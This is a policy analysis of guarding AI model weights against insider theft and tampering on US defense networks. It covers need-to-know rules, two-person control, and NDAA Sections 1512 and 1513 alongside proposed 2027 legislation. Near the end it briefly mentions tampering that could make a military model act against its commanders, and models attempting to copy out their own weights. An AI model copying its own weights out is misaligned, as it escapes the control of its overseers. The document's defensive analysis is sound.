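Limits on transfers work regardless of why the administrator is handling the file. The data pillar of the zero trust strategy includes data loss prevention, software that inspects outgoing data and can block it. Removable drives need similar limits because a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

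In 2023, Congress dropped a proposed requirement for two-person control of data transfers. That requirement would have been better suited to protecting model weights than anything in the law Congress passed, and the case for it is stronger now that AI models run on classified networks.

### Does a technician need to know a model's weights?

The need-to-know rule is of little use to a provider's technician who has to replace a failing disk holding a model's weights, or to his supervisor. On a strict reading, he should not have the file because he does not need to see the parameters, but he cannot replace the disk without handling the file. On a looser reading, he may have the file because his duties require access to it, and the rule does not further limit where he may copy it.

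It is also unclear who should decide. The rule leaves the decision to whoever holds the information, but with a hosted model, the developer usually owns the weights, the provider stores them, and the component pays for the model's answers. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to decide.

The rule concerns classified information, so it may not apply to a commercial model's weights. Loading a model trained on public data onto a secret server does not obviously make it classified, though officials may choose to treat it as classified while it is there. The rule more clearly covers weights that a component has trained further on secret reports.

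Older security practice offers a better model. An approved courier may carry a sealed package to a named recipient but may not open it. A rule for weights could list what each role may do with the file, such as storing it, checking that it is intact, restoring it to an approved machine or deleting an old version. Sending it anywhere else would require another person's approval. Software can enforce such a rule because the rule depends on the action and the destination, not on what the technician needs to understand.

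The need-to-know principle remains useful for prompts and answers, which people read. It is also a good reason to keep people who have no work to do on the servers away from them. It does not give a clear rule for the staff who must store the weights and never open them.

### The case for relying on clearances, isolation and prison

A defender of the present arrangements could say that this assessment leaves out the strongest protections, which predate the leak. An administrator of a secret cloud is a US citizen who has undergone a background investigation and has much to lose. Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Stealing trade secrets carries up to 10 years under federal law, or 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, so a prosecutor could bring charges even if the weights were not classified.

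Isolation probably matters more, because a secret or top-secret network has no ordinary connection to the internet. An administrator cannot simply upload a terabyte to a computer at home. He would have to get the file through a controlled gateway or carry it out of the building. The calculation of 2.2 hours therefore covers only the first step on such a network, and physical searches matter more than they first appear to.

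Weights are also awkward to steal, because just holding the example model in memory would take at least thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A secret report would be an easier way to impress friends in a chat room. If the same model also serves commercial customers, a foreign government may prefer to attack a copy in a less protected data center.

These are good arguments, and the theft of weights from a classified network is probably unlikely in any given year. They are weaker for GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, and for versions of a model that exist only on military networks, because a thief couldn't get those anywhere else. They also depend on people who pass an investigation and know the penalty obeying the rules. Snowden and Teixeira both had top-secret clearances, worked on isolated networks, and knew they were committing a crime. A foreign intelligence service that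 recruits an administrator can offer him money and find its own chips to run the model.

The older protections make boastful or careless insiders less of a worry. Isolation still helps against a recruited insider, but the host also needs to limit what he can copy.

### What Section 1513 requires

Congress addressed weights directly in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the department's purchasing regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework.

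The definitions are broad. The protected technology includes an acquired AI system's source code, training data and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". The contractors include any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department. A cloud provider that has never trained a model is covered if it keeps one on its servers for the department. A company might argue that the department has only rented access to its model and has not "acquired" it. That reading would be strange for a law that expressly covers hosting, but the regulations should settle the point.

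The framework must cover insider threats, but the clause that mentions them refers to the department's own workforce, and most host administrators work for other employers. They fall under a separate clause on the theft of AI systems or data, and under the general instruction to cover all relevant aspects of security. Its drafters could remove any doubt by naming contractors' administrators in the framework.

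Congress wanted the strictest requirements for the most capable systems, which hostile hackers are most likely to want. At the top level, contractors must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". This would change little for a model on SIPRNet, which is already a national security system. It could change much more for a powerful model on an unclassified network, or for the copy a developer keeps on its own machines. If officials took the comparison seriously, they would have to consider user activity monitoring for the administrators of those machines too.

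Section 1513 does not mention Section 1537, although the U.S. Code prints both among the same notes. It also does not mention privileged accounts, temporary rights or two-person control. It requires officials to fit the rules to each contractor's task, such as storage or hosting, and to include measures of progress. Officials could require narrow roles for everyone who can reach the weights, or only training and a written policy.

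#### Cost, speed and the missing deadline

The secretary must weigh the security benefits against slower AI development and deployment. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this balancing with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, which included the line "speed wins". They expect the department to lean toward speed and urge Congress to check that the department analyzes the trade-off rigorously. Their concern seems justified, because narrow roles and second approvers slow down maintenance visibly every day, whereas the thefts they prevent are hard to observe.

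Section 1513 sets no date for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. Officials must build the framework as an extension of existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC began with the defense act for fiscal year 2020, and the department did not finalize it until autumn 2025. At a similar pace, binding rules for AI hosts would arrive in the early 2030s.

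On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start on 10 November, and began reviewing how to make compliance less burdensome, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The suspension does not repeal Section 1513, and officials can build on other standards, but CMMC is harder to extend while its future is under review.

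### Section 1512 and the reports due in 2026

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and put into effect a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats including model tampering, data leakage and "model extraction".

Model extraction usually means querying a model many times and using the answers to build an imitation. An administrator who copies the weights doesn't need to do that. The policy could still cover the copying under data leakage, or under the auditing and monitoring standards that Section 1512 also requires. Section 1513 is clearer because it mentions both theft and weights.

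An administrator who can copy a model's weights can often alter or replace them too. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), from an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, warns that malicious insiders could make a military model act against its commanders' intentions. Narrow roles would help against both theft and tampering, while limits on outgoing data would help only against theft. The same analysis describes Section 6601 of the act, which makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for identifying weaknesses in advanced AI systems that hostile states could use for theft or sabotage. The agency's findings would not oblige a host to fix a weakness, but they could give those drafting the Section 1513 framework better information about the threat.

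Congress asked for two reports in 2026:

- **By 16 June:** an update to the defense committees on how the department was carrying out Section 1513.
- **By 31 August:** the findings of a full review of the department's AI security under Section 1512, including gaps in its protections and commercial tools for controlling access.

There is little public evidence of what Congress received. A second opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that the June deadline had passed and argued that the contents of the framework mattered more than the report. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, listed the June update but did not say whether it had arrived. Neither section requires the department to publish what it sends, so the committees could have both documents without the public knowing.

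The contract rules will be easier to track because companies have to see them in order to comply. A change to the purchasing regulations would be good evidence that the framework had begun to affect hosts. A report to Congress, however good, would not change the rights of the hosts' administrators.

### Would the fiscal year 2027 act change anything?

The 2027 defense authorization bill has not changed anything yet. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's. Most Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran rather than to the AI provisions. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's text.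 No final version appears to have emerged by early December.

The early House text would mainly speed up the use of AI. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which contains a subcommittee's proposals from May, would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release and create a way to deploy them at several classification levels. The process would have to fit with Sections 1512 and 1513 of the previous year's act, which is a sensible safeguard if the policy and the framework are ready. Otherwise, the department could install new models every month under rules that do not yet cover the people who host them. Each additional network would also add a copy of the weights and probably more administrators who could reach it.

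The same text would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. It defines an incident as something an AI system does, such as causing unintended harm or operating outside approved limits. A person copying the weights might not fit that definition, because the model has done nothing unusual. But excessive administrator rights might count as a reportable vulnerability, and contractors' staff could report one in good faith without the department punishing them. A worried host administrator could then raise the problem without going through his own supervisor. A separate provision would require a plan to modernize top-secret networks, including their AI computing equipment. That plan would be a natural place to set a date for ending permanent administrator rights on JWICS.

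The Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closer to the subject. Section 1634 is titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", and Section 1655 concerns prototypes of secure AI data centers. Voluntary guidance could help a company that already wants to limit its administrators, but it would not compel other companies to do so. Another section would streamline approvals for the gateways that move data between networks of different classification. Faster approvals would not necessarily weaken these gateways, but isolated networks rely on them to keep large files from leaving.

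The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants security standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and a plan for private data centers on military bases. A data center on a base would have guards and gates, but the company's administrators could keep their existing accounts. The standards for agents may matter as much as the rules for people if hosts start giving agents administrator rights.

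A separate proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would define an incident to include unauthorized access to weights, credible evidence of an attempt to steal them, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the bill on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill defines a covered contractor as a company that "develops or provides" an advanced model to the department, so a cloud company that only rents out the machines could argue that it isn't covered, even though its administrators may be able to copy the weights.
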